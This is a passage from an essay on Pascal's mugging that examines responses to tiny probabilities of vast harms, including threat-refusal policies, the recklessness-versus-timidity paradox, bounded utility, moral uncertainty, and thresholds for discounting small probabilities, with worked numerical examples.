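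This differs from ignoring small probabilities in general. The mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out in the next few seconds, though the chance of his doing so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. Stepping away lowers every one of these chances, and no opposite possibility offsets the reduction, so Pascal can't cancel them and he steps back.

The mugger argues that giving his word should raise Pascal's credence at least a little. Hiller and Hasan reply that someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. Suppose Pascal's credence that the man had such powers was 10⁻¹⁶ before the mugger spoke. Suppose also that one in a million beings with those powers would try to get a wallet this way, compared with one in a thousand ordinary strangers in a dark alley. An ordinary stranger is then a thousand times more likely to make the request, and Pascal's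 credence falls to about 10⁻¹⁹.

This is a good reason to trust the mugger less, but it doesn't make a and b equal. It divides Pascal's credence by a thousand, which the mugger can offset by promising a thousand times as much. The request is also evidence about what a being with such powers would do. Of those who promise a reward for a wallet, more will presumably reward people who pay than people who refuse.

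The larger the promise, the closer b must be to a for Pascal to keep his wallet. If the wallet is worth one day and a is 10⁻¹⁶, he should refuse a promise of 10¹⁸ days only if b is more than 99% of a. For a promise of 10³⁰ days, b can fall short of a by no more than one part in 10¹⁴. Since N has no limit, b must equal a exactly to protect Pascal from paying without creating the opposite problem. If b is even slightly larger than a, a large enough N makes refusing worth more than anything he owns, and he should give up his house to avoid handing over his wallet.

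Commenters on the 2007 post argued about whether such a balance is possible. One noted that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might, for all we know, cause endless suffering in a world outside our own, yet nobody avoids typing it, because it might just as easily prevent the suffering. Another accepted this argument for the keyboard but not for the mugger, whose threat is at least slight evidence. Yudkowsky doubted even the keyboard case, since there is no reason a machine that calculated the two probabilities would get exactly the same number for both. In *Pascal's Muggle* he adds that even if the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the mugger's words would not be equally likely under both.

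Hiller and Hasan concede that some of these possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense". They claim that Pascal has no reason to give either side a greater total. But having no reason to think one side greater isn't the same as having reason to think them equal. If Pascal thought them equal, the slightest further evidence would settle the matter. Suppose he learns that the mugger has kept some small promises. That should raise *a* at least slightly, and with 10³⁰ days at stake, a slight increase is enough. If Pascal still refuses, as most people would, his reason can't be that the two sides balance.

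He might instead say that he has only a range of credences, not definite ones. If a − b could be anything from −10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ and N is 10³⁰, the expected value of paying could be anything from minus ten billion to plus ten billion days. Expected value then doesn't determine whether he should pay, so he needs some other rule to justify keeping his wallet.

It is even harder to show that the possibilities balance when they form an endless series. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal cancel two series if he can pair their members one to one. Suppose that paying and refusing each offer infinitely many possible rewards, and that each reward adds a millionth of a day to the expected value. We can pair the first reward for paying with the first for refusing, and so on, with nothing left over. But we can also set aside the first ten million rewards for paying and pair the rest with all the rewards for refusing.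 Every pair still cancels, but the rewards we set aside make paying better by 10 days.

The argument from opposite possibilities works best when there is no mugger. Someone who only imagines that the next person they meet may secretly offer bliss in return for a wallet has no more evidence for this story than for its opposite, and can reasonably treat the two alike. Once someone makes the offer, or there is any other evidence for one side, the argument requires more precise credences than anyone has.

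### Refusing threats as a policy

An agent can also take into account the further threats that paying would encourage. A simple model shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose 1,000 people might threaten the agent this year to get 5 dollars. Making a threat takes each of them time and trouble, worth amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10 dollars. If they know that the agent pays, the 500 whose time and trouble are worth less than 5 dollars will threaten it. If they know that it refuses, none of them can profit, but one will make the threat anyway, out of spite or curiosity. Let q be the chance that someone whose threat the agent refuses will carry it out, and let L be the harm, in dollars.

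- An agent that always pays loses 500 × 5 = 2,500 dollars a year.
- An agent that always refuses loses q × L in expectation.

Refusing is therefore the better policy if q × L is less than $2,500. An agent that considers each threat separately compares q × L with $5, so it will pay in many cases where it would do better to be known for refusing.

The policy multiplies the loss the mugger must threaten by 500, which is no help if the mugger can name any figure. If q is 10⁻¹⁶, an agent that judges each threat by itself pays once L is above 5 × 10¹⁶ dollars, and an agent that takes its reputation into account pays once L is above 2.5 × 10¹⁹. Adding three zeros to a threat that moves the first agent is therefore enough to move the second. One commenter on the 2007 post accepted this conclusion, arguing that if paying still has the higher expected value after allowing for all the effects of seeming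 vulnerable, then one should pay, since "3^^^^3 people is too many to get wrong".

Refusing can have the higher expected value, however large the threatened loss L is, if paying leads to more harm of the same kind. Suppose the agent has only 2,450 dollars to spend on threats. It can pay 5 dollars each to 490 of the 500 people who threaten it, leaving ten unpaid. Its expected harm from those ten is 10 × q × L, compared with q × L for the agent that refuses everyone. Both amounts grow in proportion to L, so threatening a larger loss doesn't help the mugger. An agent might therefore refuse vast threats because it cares about vast harms, since a reputation for paying would attract more threats than it could pay off. But this depends on how many more threats paying would attract, and a mugger can say that nobody else will ever hear of the payment. If the agent believes him, it is back to comparing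 q × L with 5 dollars.

To keep refusing even then, the agent must choose a policy in advance and follow it when breaking it would have the higher expected value. In the repeated game discussed earlier, the principal collected 10 in every round by committing to punish refusals just often enough. If the agent commits to refusing first, and the principal knows this, the commitment can remove the principal's reason to make threats. But a policy deters only people who know about it and care about the money. Yudkowsky's mugger wants the five dollars to make a point at a conference on decision theory. If the agent gives any credence to a mugger who would make his threat regardless of the policy and carry it out, a large enough L will dominate the choice of policy, just as it dominated the choice of whether to pay.

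Deterrence also gives the agent no reason to refuse an offer. A reputation for accepting offers will attract more of them, but the agent expects to gain from each one. If 500 muggers a year make Bostrom's Pascal the same offer, he gives up 500 happy days and expects 50,000 in return. Deterrence doesn't apply to asteroids either, because refusing to pay for protection against them doesn't make an impact less likely.

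A policy of refusing may, however, discourage people who invent hazards. If people learn that Balfour's Pascal will buy a pint for anyone who says it will help to save humanity, he can expect to hear many more such stories. His policy affects what people tell him about a danger but not the danger itself, so he has to distinguish the two.

Muggers can also turn a threat into an offer. "Pay me or I will kill these people" becomes "pay me and I will save these people, who are about to die". To tell the two apart, the agent would need to know what would have happened to the victims if the mugger had never expected any money, and its only source for that is the mugger. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill people in his 2007 version and offers to save them in his 2013 version, asking for five dollars in both.

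## Recklessness and timidity about harm

After considering all these replies, an agent may still have a small credence in a vast harm and no good reason to lower it further. It could then decline to let so small a chance determine its actions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every consistent way of doing this has an unwelcome consequence.

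Their example takes place at a deathbed. God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like a bargain. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is

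0.999^50,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²²

which is less than 1 in 10²¹. The person dies that night.

Someone who approves of all such trades is reckless, and someone who rejects one of them on principle is timid. More exactly:

- An agent is reckless if, for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some larger good that it would rather have with that probability.
- An agent is timid if, for some good, it won't accept even a slight drop in probability in return for any increase in size. This must be true however strictly we define "slight".

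Many authors call recklessness "fanaticism". The proof that an agent must be one or the other follows the devil's method.

1. Take any sure good x and any probability p above zero, and suppose the agent is not timid when "slight" means a drop of 0.1%.
2. Then there is some larger good x₁ that it would rather have with probability 0.999 than have x for certain. There is also some x₂ that it would rather have with probability 0.999² than have x₁ with probability 0.999, and so on.
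3. After enough steps the probability is down to p. For a p of 10⁻¹⁶ this takes about 37,000 steps.
4. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it prefers the last gamble to x for certain. Since x and p could be anything, the agent is reckless.

An agent can escape both only by giving up transitivity, which exposes it to money pumps.

### The same trades with suffering

For harms, the devil's offers run in the opposite direction, starting with an agent who faces a tiny chance of suffering for 10^50,000 years. The devil offers to cut the suffering to a tenth of its length if the agent accepts a probability about 0.1% higher than the current one. This looks like an excellent trade, and so does each of the next 49,999.

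| Trades made | Years of suffering | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 25,000 | 10^25,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 49,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 49,999 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has accepted a certain year of suffering to avoid a harm that almost certainly would not have happened. This isn't a money pump, because the agent considers the year of suffering better than the risk it started with and approves of every trade, as Pascal approves of paying the mugger.

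An agent is negatively reckless if it would suffer any sure harm to avoid a risk of a large enough harm, however small the probability above zero. It is negatively timid if there is some harm that it would let grow by any amount in return for a slightly lower probability. The same proof as before shows that a transitive agent must be one or the other. A mugger can exploit negative recklessness with a single threat, but the same disposition leads an agent to pay for protection against an asteroid.

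An expected-value maximiser is negatively reckless if harms can be bad without limit, so a mugger can always threaten a harm large enough to make the agent comply. If badness has a limit B, the agent won't accept a sure harm x to avoid another harm whose probability is below badness(x)/B, however large that other harm is. An expected-value maximiser can therefore be negatively timid only if value has a lower limit.

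Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has a lower limit. They are sceptical that further years of happy life matter less and less, and find it even less plausible that further years of bad life become less bad. A timid agent can't appeal to caution either. Caution might explain why someone keeps a sure good instead of gambling for a greater one, but near a lower limit on value, an agent must gamble with the worst outcomes, because making them worse hardly counts.

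### Bounded utility

Bounding the utility function is the main way to be timid while still maximising expected utility. A simple example for h days of suffering is

u(h) = −B × h / (B + h)

While h is much smaller than B, each day lowers utility by nearly 1. As h grows, utility approaches −B but never reaches it.

Suppose a mugger threatens the agent with suffering, the agent's credence in the threat is 10⁻¹⁶, and paying is as bad as one day of suffering. The threat can never count for more than 10⁻¹⁶ × B. If B is 10¹⁵, that is a tenth of a day, so the agent refuses to pay however much suffering the mugger threatens. If B is 10¹⁸, the agent pays when threatened with about 1.01 × 10¹⁶ days, only slightly more than the 10¹⁶ days the mugger would need if utility had no limit.

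A limit low enough to stop muggers also affects which risks the agent will accept for money. If B is 10¹⁵, the agent will accept a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a harm of any size in exchange for anything worth more than a thousandth of a day. Someone with an enormous liability can therefore pay this agent almost nothing to take it on. The price is fair by the agent's own utilities, but if every day of suffering counts equally, the expected loss can be as large as the other party likes.

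The agent also gambles when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose we measure suffering in years and B is one million. A million years of suffering for certain then has a utility of −500,000. A coin toss between no suffering and N years has a utility above −500,000 for every finite N, so the agent would rather toss the coin, even if losing means a trillion trillion years of suffering.

Beckstead and Thomas add that agents with bounded utility also make some strange bets on unlikely outcomes. In their example, the people of a utopia have good historical records showing that the past was as happy as the present, but a conspiracy might have forged them. If the records are genuine, the world's value is already near its upper limit, and further benefits add almost nothing. The utopians might therefore choose an action that would help a few people only if the records are forged over one that would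 help everyone alive if they are genuine.

### Events nobody can change

The utopians' choice depends on a past they can't affect. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) develops this into an objection to timidity by adapting an older argument about population. If the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare, then whether it is good to have a child depends on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Critics called this absurd, since nothing we do now affects the Egyptians.

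The bounded utility function above has the same fault. With B at 10¹⁵ days, the agent refused to pay the mugger. Now suppose it learns that creatures in remote galaxies have already suffered for 10¹⁶ days, and that it should count their suffering in the total. One further day of suffering now lowers utility by only 1/121 as much as before. The largest loss of utility the threat could cause has also fallen, but only to 1/11 of what it was. A threat of 10¹⁸ days is therefore enough to make the agent pay, although nothing about the mugger has changed.

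Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory that gives weight to what happens far away has this kind of problem. Their argument is about creating good lives, but it works equally well for deaths. Suppose n people in a remote galaxy will die with probability p, whatever we do. We have to choose between two policies. Policy Large would kill N people here in exactly the cases in which the remote people die. Policy Small would kill n people here in certain other cases, which have probability q.

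| Probability | p | q | 1 − p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote deaths | n | 0 | 0 |
| All deaths under Large | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| All deaths under Small | n | n | 0 |

If we count everyone, Large brings n + N deaths with probability p, and Small brings n deaths with a slightly higher probability, p + q. For a negatively timid agent, there are values of n, p and q for which Large is no worse than Small, however big N is. N can be a trillion times n while p is a trillion times q. The agent is then willing to choose Large over Small because of deaths elsewhere that the agent can't prevent, even though Large kills a trillion times as many people here, with a trillion times the probability.

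### Better for no one and worse for some

Bounded utility can also conflict with people's interests. Kosonen shows that if an outcome's value depends on total welfare, and the utility of that total is bounded, the theory sometimes favours prospects that are better for no one and worse for some people.

A simple case uses the same function, with B again at a million years. A government must choose between one year of suffering for each of a million people and a coin toss that gives everyone either three years of suffering or none. The coin toss raises each person's expected suffering from 1 year to 1.5. But the total is a million years in the first case, with a utility of −500,000, and the toss has an expected utility of

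½ × (−1,000,000 × 3,000,000 / 4,000,000) = −375,000

The government tosses the coin. But if less expected suffering is better for each person, everyone would be better off with the guaranteed year.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, uses a similar idea to argue for recklessness about saving lives. A volcano threatens a small island with one inhabitant and a large island with four. A rescue boat is certain to reach the small island if it goes there, but has only a 1/3 chance of reaching the large one. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the boat heads for the small island, everyone has a 1/5 chance of being saved. If it heads for the large one, everyone has a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15. Since that is better for all five, the boat should go to the large island. But it shouldn't matter which people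 are saved, so the boat should also go there when everyone's location is known.

With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance is n/(n + m) or p × m/(n + m). Going to the large island is therefore better whenever

p × m > n

This is true however small p is, as long as m is large enough. Nobody in the argument has to weigh the size of a benefit against its probability, since each person just prefers the better chance of survival. Even someone who ignores tiny probabilities in their own life could accept that. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that a choice is better when it gives everyone a better chance, that it doesn't matter who is saved, that "better" is transitive, or that two options are equally good when their outcomes are equally good in every case.

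### Wilkinson's defence of recklessness

Most people object to recklessness because it seems obviously wrong. Wilkinson replies that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In other experiments, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people intuitively treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions are a poor guide to probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁶.

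Kowalczyk thinks the unease may be reasonable even if recklessness is correct. Suppose an expert reports that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's margin of error is just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Someone who could instead save one life for certain would be right to doubt that the donation is better. This supports hesitation when the estimates are rough, but not when the possible harm is so large that even the lowest estimate favours paying.

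Wilkinson also presents timid agents with a dilemma about scale. In the version for harms, there is a harm x and a probability p such that the agent would rather run a risk p of any harm, however large, than suffer x for certain. The question is then what the agent would do to avoid harms smaller than x.

An agent that won't accept one harm to avoid the risk may still accept a smaller one. The bounded agent with B at 10¹⁵ days, for example, will suffer for an hour, but not for a day, to remove a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a vast harm. Multiplying every harm in the choice by 24 therefore reverses its preference. Wilkinson finds this incoherent if the numbers measure moral value itself, because one unit of value can't be worth less than another.

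Alternatively, the agent would run the risk to avoid even a pinprick. Then there are two probabilities between p and 1, as close together as we like, such that the agent finds any disaster at the lower probability no worse than a pinprick at the higher one. Nobody could estimate probabilities accurately enough to follow such preferences.

Recklessness also has serious drawbacks. A negatively reckless agent will accept any finite amount of certain suffering to avoid the slightest chance of endless suffering, because it would do the same to avoid an equal chance of some finite amount, and endless suffering is worse. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is reckless about goods and almost sure that nobody can ever create infinite value. It may still spend nearly all its resources trying to create it instead of building a utopia.

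### Russell's doubts about the arguments

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind the arguments from remote events conflict with recklessness. The argument about the remote galaxy relies on separability, the principle that adding the same remote prospect to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that this is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, a principle that even most critics of expected utility accept. Applied to deaths, stochastic dominance says that one prospect is better than another if, for every number of deaths, it is no more likely to cause at least that many, and for some number it is less likely to.

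The proof uses lotteries like the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each coin toss. Russell's version counts happy lives, but the proof works equally well with deaths. In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and 2ⁿ people die if this takes n tosses. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but one death fewer in every case, so both are better than W. By separability, X here and Y in a remote galaxy must then be better than W in both places. But an extra coin toss can link the lotteries. If it lands heads, X kills one person and Y kills one fewer than twice the number W kills. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes.

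| Extra coin, tosses needed | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y together kill exactly as many people as two copies of W in every case, so the pair can't be better than two copies of W. A defender of the galaxy argument could restrict separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which is all the argument needs. Russell suspects that any reason to believe the restricted principle is equally a reason to believe the general one.

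Wilkinson's other argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know even less than about Egypt. With enough uncertainty about remote events, stochastic dominance can favour a long shot that an agent would otherwise reject. Suppose the agent isn't reckless but thinks that known remote events make no difference to its choice. It then knows that, whatever it learned about the Indus Valley, it would stop preferring the long shot. Wilkinson finds it more absurd to prefer the long shot despite knowing this than to be reckless.

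Russell replies that the principle behind this argument also counts against recklessness. According to the principle, if no possible answer to a question would make one option better than another, that option isn't better before we know the answer. But a reckless agent can build a gamble that it prefers to each of the gamble's possible results, which may also give an opponent a way to exploit the agent. If two such gambles are independent and one has slightly better prizes, the agent prefers the other gamble to whatever the better one yields. The principle then implies that the gamble with better prizes isn't better, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

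Russell has a further result that matters especially for harms. Suppose the utility of n happy lives is

U(n) = −2^(−n)

An agent that gives n good lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ is timid about creating them, because that utility always lies between −1 and 0. Remote events that it is sure of don't affect its choices, because adding k good lives to every outcome divides every utility by the same amount, 2ᵏ. But if unhappy lives count as negative numbers, n of them have a utility of −2ⁿ, which has no lower limit. The agent would then accept one unhappy life for certain to avoid a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 54 unhappy lives. An agent with linear values would accept it only to avoid the same chance of more than 10¹⁶ unhappy lives. A gentler curve would require more than 54, but some number would always be enough.

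Russell proves that this result does not depend on the formula. If known remote events never matter, and a large enough change in one place can always make up for a change in another, then some standard principles about risk imply that the agent is reckless about goods, harms, or both. An agent could avoid this recklessness by setting a separate limit on the value of each region of the universe, but then no improvement in a region near its limit could make up for a large loss elsewhere. Russell finds all the consistent positions strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

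### Small changes in probability

The mugger asks the agent to compare a sure loss with a tiny chance of disaster. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices are rarely like this. Someone who works to prevent human extinction may be making a substantial danger very slightly smaller. A voter similarly makes a tiny difference to a candidate's chances, which may already be about even.

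Bounded utility gives much less protection when an immense disaster is already likely. The agent with B at 10¹⁵ refused to give up a day to remove a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of an immense harm, because removing it was worth only 0.1 of a day. Now suppose the disaster is already 95% likely, and giving up a day would lower that probability by 10⁻¹⁶. The reduction is still worth 0.1 of a day, but giving up the day now counts as a loss of only about 0.05, because one more day of suffering hardly matters if the disaster happens, so the agent gives it up.

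Some agents might want to refuse all such trades, whatever the existing danger. Tarsney proves that this leads to circular preferences. Suppose an agent would always rather accept a 1 in 1,000 increase in the chance of a much worse outcome than suffer one more year for certain. It faces 1,000 equally likely cases, with 1,000 years of suffering in each. Someone offers to remove one year from every case if the agent will accept 1,001 extra years in case 1, and it agrees. The same offer is then made for each of the other cases in turn, and the agent agrees each time. Every case has now lost 1,000 years and gained 1,001, so the agent will suffer 1,001 years whatever happens, and it would prefer the 1,000 years it started with.

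This loss is certain, unlike that of the mugger's victim. However, an agent that ignores only changes below 10⁻¹⁵ would have to make at least 10¹⁵ trades before it returned to where it started, so exploiting it in this way would be difficult. Tarsney still considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

The argument doesn't show that everyone must be reckless. Tarsney favours a permissive position between recklessness and timidity, on which an agent may have no preference between a sure thing and a long shot. Once it chooses one, from then on it treats that choice as a preference and accepts whatever the preference implies. In the example, such an agent can accept 999 trades but must refuse the last, because it has always preferred 1,000 years of suffering to 1,001.

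This policy prevents the certain loss, but after 999 trades the agent has a 99.9% chance of 1,002 years of suffering, two more than it faced at the start, and a 0.1% chance of one year. Under the permissive view, an agent can refuse a mugger without claiming that everyone should, but the view gives no guidance on when refusing is wise. Tarsney grants that the only reason given for preferring this view to recklessness is that recklessness is so counterintuitive.

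### Uncertainty about which theory is right

An agent that is unsure whether to be reckless might hope that a high credence in timidity is enough to protect it. Beckstead and Thomas show that it isn't if the agent handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility. Suppose that each theory it takes seriously ranks prospects by expected utility, with utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, and that the agent ranks them by the expectation of its own function u. Suppose also that the agent follows the theories whenever they all agree, and prefers the better option if some theories favour it and the rest are neutral. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its utility function must then be a weighted sum

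u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

in which every weight is positive. If all the theories agree that more suffering is worse and one of the functions has no lower limit, the sum has no lower limit either. The agent is then negatively reckless, however small the weight on that theory.

For example, an agent might give the bounded theory, with B at 10¹⁵, a weight of about 1, and give a weight of one in a million to a theory on which every day of suffering counts equally. If its credence in the mugger's threat is 10⁻¹⁶, it pays once the threat reaches about 10²² days of suffering. Without the bounded theory, it would pay at just over 10¹⁶ days. The agent's near-certainty that harms have limited weight therefore only raises the threat the mugger must make by a factor of about a million.

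One could respond to this by handling moral uncertainty differently. Beckstead and Thomas mention Gustafsson and Torpman's proposal that an agent should follow the theory in which it has the highest credence. If only two theories are in play, the agent keeps its wallet when it is 51% confident in the timid one but hands it over when it is 49% confident. A small change in its moral views can therefore affect its decision more than anything the mugger says.

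## Ignoring very small probabilities

Instead of limiting value, an agent can treat any chance below some threshold as zero and maximise expected value over the remaining outcomes. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a cousin of the Bernoulli who wrote about Caius, suggested this in the early eighteenth century as a solution to the St Petersburg game. If the game pays 2ⁿ dollars when the first head comes on toss n, each possible n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ, or one dollar, to the expected value. The total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Nicolaus wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

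### Where to put the threshold

Kosonen reports the thresholds that later writers chose, and their reasons:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 will die within a day. Reasonable people, he thought, ignore that chance.
- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, and Condorcet thought it would keep nobody awake.
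- The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in 2019, chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance that a fair coin will land tails fifty times in a row.

Monton thinks people may set their own thresholds, within reason. The choice can make a large difference, since the St Petersburg game is worth about 13 dollars with Buffon's threshold and about 50 with Monton's.

A useful threshold should let an agent refuse a mugger without making it ignore real dangers. Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) describes a more believable mugger, who threatens to order a nuclear strike unless he gets a wallet. Some people can start a nuclear war, so the victim might give this threat a credence of one in a billion. With several billion lives at stake, the expected loss from refusing is several lives. The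 table compares these muggers with a real danger that has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

| Threshold | Counts Bostrom's mugger? | Counts the nuclear threat? | Counts the 1 in 100,000 danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | No | No | No |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | No | No | Yes |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | No | Yes | Yes |

Of these thresholds, only Condorcet's gives the desired answer in all three cases, though one in a million would also work. But with either threshold, the agent must also ignore a one in a billion chance that an asteroid will kill as many people as the nuclear strike. The agent is also as reckless as before when probabilities are just above the threshold. With Condorcet's threshold, an agent with unbounded utilities will accept any sure harm to avoid a 1 in 140,000 chance of a large enough one. Kosonen concludes that no threshold rules out all the objectionable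 choices without also ruling out acceptable ones, although a vague threshold might reduce the problem.

Just below the threshold, the agent has the opposite fault, which someone can exploit to offload a liability. An agent with Buffon's threshold will accept a 1 in 10,001 chance of losing everything it owns in exchange for one cent. Yoaav Isaacs's 2016 paper *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* criticised the whole approach. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* summarises the objection as being that people who ignore small probabilities pass up long shots worth taking and accept enormous risks for trivial rewards.

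### Four ways to ignore a small probability

A threshold alone isn't a decision rule, because the agent also has to know what the small probability refers to. Suppose someone offers an agent a fee to cover three kinds of disaster, at most one of which can happen. The results below include the fee.

| Event | Probability | Result for the agent, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 6 in 100,000 | −1,000,000 |
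| Flood | 6 in 100,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Earthquake | 3 in 100,000 | −10,000,000 |
| None of these | 99,985 in 100,000 | +100 |

The expected value is about −320 dollars, so an agent that values money linearly should refuse. An agent with Buffon's threshold of 10 in 100,000 may accept or refuse, depending on which of four rules it follows.

- Naive discounting ignores every outcome with a probability below the threshold and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. Losing 1,000,000 has a total probability of 12 in 100,000, so it counts. Losing 10,000,000 doesn't. The contract is worth about −20 dollars and the agent refuses.
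- State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. If fire, flood and earthquake are three separate states, the agent ignores them all. The contract is worth 100 dollars and it accepts.
- Stochastic discounting considers the chance of doing at least so well or at least so badly. The chance of losing at least 1,000,000 is 15 in 100,000, which is above the threshold, but the chance of losing at least 10,000,000 is only 3 in 100,000. The agent therefore treats the earthquake as another loss of 1,000,000. The contract is worth about −50 dollars and it refuses.
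- Tail discounting puts the outcomes in order from worst to best, cuts a probability of 10 in 100,000 from each end and rescales the rest. The cut removes the earthquake and more than half of the chance of losing 1,000,000, leaving 5 in 100,000. The contract is worth about 50 dollars and the agent accepts.

Agents that accept have an expected loss of 320 dollars by their own probabilities, even though nobody has deceived them or knows more than they do.

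*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) proposes something close to stochastic discounting. The agent chooses a high cut-off that the value has only a small chance of exceeding and a low one that it has only a small chance of falling below, then replaces any value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. With a chance of 10 in 100,000 at each end, the contract is again worth −50 dollars. Pruss motivates this method with a game that pays a whole number of dollars, picked at random between −1 and some very large N. The game is plainly worth playing, but each outcome is so improbable that naive discounting ignores them all.

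### Choosing the option that is never better

Statewise dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Naive discounting violates this principle. If two contracts are identical except that one carries a tiny chance of ruin, an agent who discounts naively considers them equally good.

Kosonen shows that letting the ignored outcomes break ties isn't enough to solve the problem. In a version of her example with losses in place of gains, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores probabilities below 3 in 100.

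| Number picked | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract A | −10 | −10 | −100 | 0 |
| Contract B | −10 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

B is never better than A, and it is 90 dollars worse if the machine picks 50. But under both contracts the agent ignores the numbers that lose 100 dollars. This leaves A with 50 losing numbers out of 99, an expected loss of 5.05 dollars, and B with 49 out of 98, an expected loss of 5 dollars. The agent therefore prefers B, and a tie-breaking rule would not change that. An opponent has made the contract more attractive to the agent by raising one of its losses from 10 dollars to 100.

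State discounting gets this case right if the agent ignores the numbers 50 and 51 under both contracts and then breaks the tie. But it has to decide what counts as one state. If it describes the world in enough detail, every state is too improbable to count. Kosonen's remedy is to merge any states that make no difference to the options under comparison, and this causes trouble of its own. Suppose the threshold is 2 in 100 and the agent compares three options two at a time:

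- A loses 1,000 dollars on the numbers 1 and 2, and nothing otherwise.
- B always loses 10 dollars.
- C loses 1,000 dollars on the number 1, and 1 dollar otherwise.

When the agent compares A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 in 100. The agent takes this state into account, so it prefers B. When it compares B and C, the number 1 is a state by itself and the agent ignores it, so it prefers C. When it compares C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the agent ignores both, so it prefers A, which makes its preferences cyclic.

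Comparing all the options at once removes the circular preferences but lets an opponent change the agent's choice by adding an option. When the agent can only accept or refuse the disaster contract, fire and flood have the same result and form one state with a probability of 12 in 100,000. The agent counts this state and refuses. Suppose the opponent adds a third option, 40 dollars for covering fire alone. Fire and flood no longer have the same results under every option, so they become separate states, each below the threshold. The agent ignores both and accepts the full contract for 100 dollars, which it would have refused without the third option, even though it doesn't choose that option. If the agent instead fixes the states by comparing each option only with doing nothing, it again prefers contract B to contract A.

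Stochastic and tail discounting, with ties broken by ordinary expected value, avoid the mistake about contracts A and B, but they have other problems. One form of stochastic discounting measures gains and losses from the agent's present position, and Kosonen notes that it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance. The other form measures final outcomes, so whether the agent ignores a possible loss of 1,000 dollars can depend on how much it has in the bank. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like those of recklessness or to circular preferences. Both rules also violate Independence, which exposes an agent who follows them to a money pump.

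Tail discounting works against the mugger only if nothing else is likely to turn out as badly as his threat. Suppose the agent already gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 to an equally terrible fate from some other cause. That fate is too probable to fall entirely within the tail, so the agent gives full weight to removing the further 10⁻¹⁶ chance of it that the mugger adds. The mugger gains nothing by threatening something still worse, but his original threat may be enough. The rule handles a genuine 1 in 100,000 danger better, because with a threshold of one in a million, the agent ignores at most a tenth of it.

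### Dividing a danger until it disappears

Smith gives an example in which the way a risk is described determines whether it is ignored. He is thinking of drilling into a wall to hang a painting, and one in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, which are equally harmful. Suppose he ignores any outcome with a probability below a threshold of 1 in 15,000. If "releasing asbestos dust" is one outcome, its probability of 1 in 10,000 is above the threshold, and the danger may well outweigh the pleasure of the painting. If releasing blue dust and releasing brown dust are two outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills.

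Expected value is the same under either description, because

1/20,000 × harm + 1/20,000 × harm = 1/10,000 × harm

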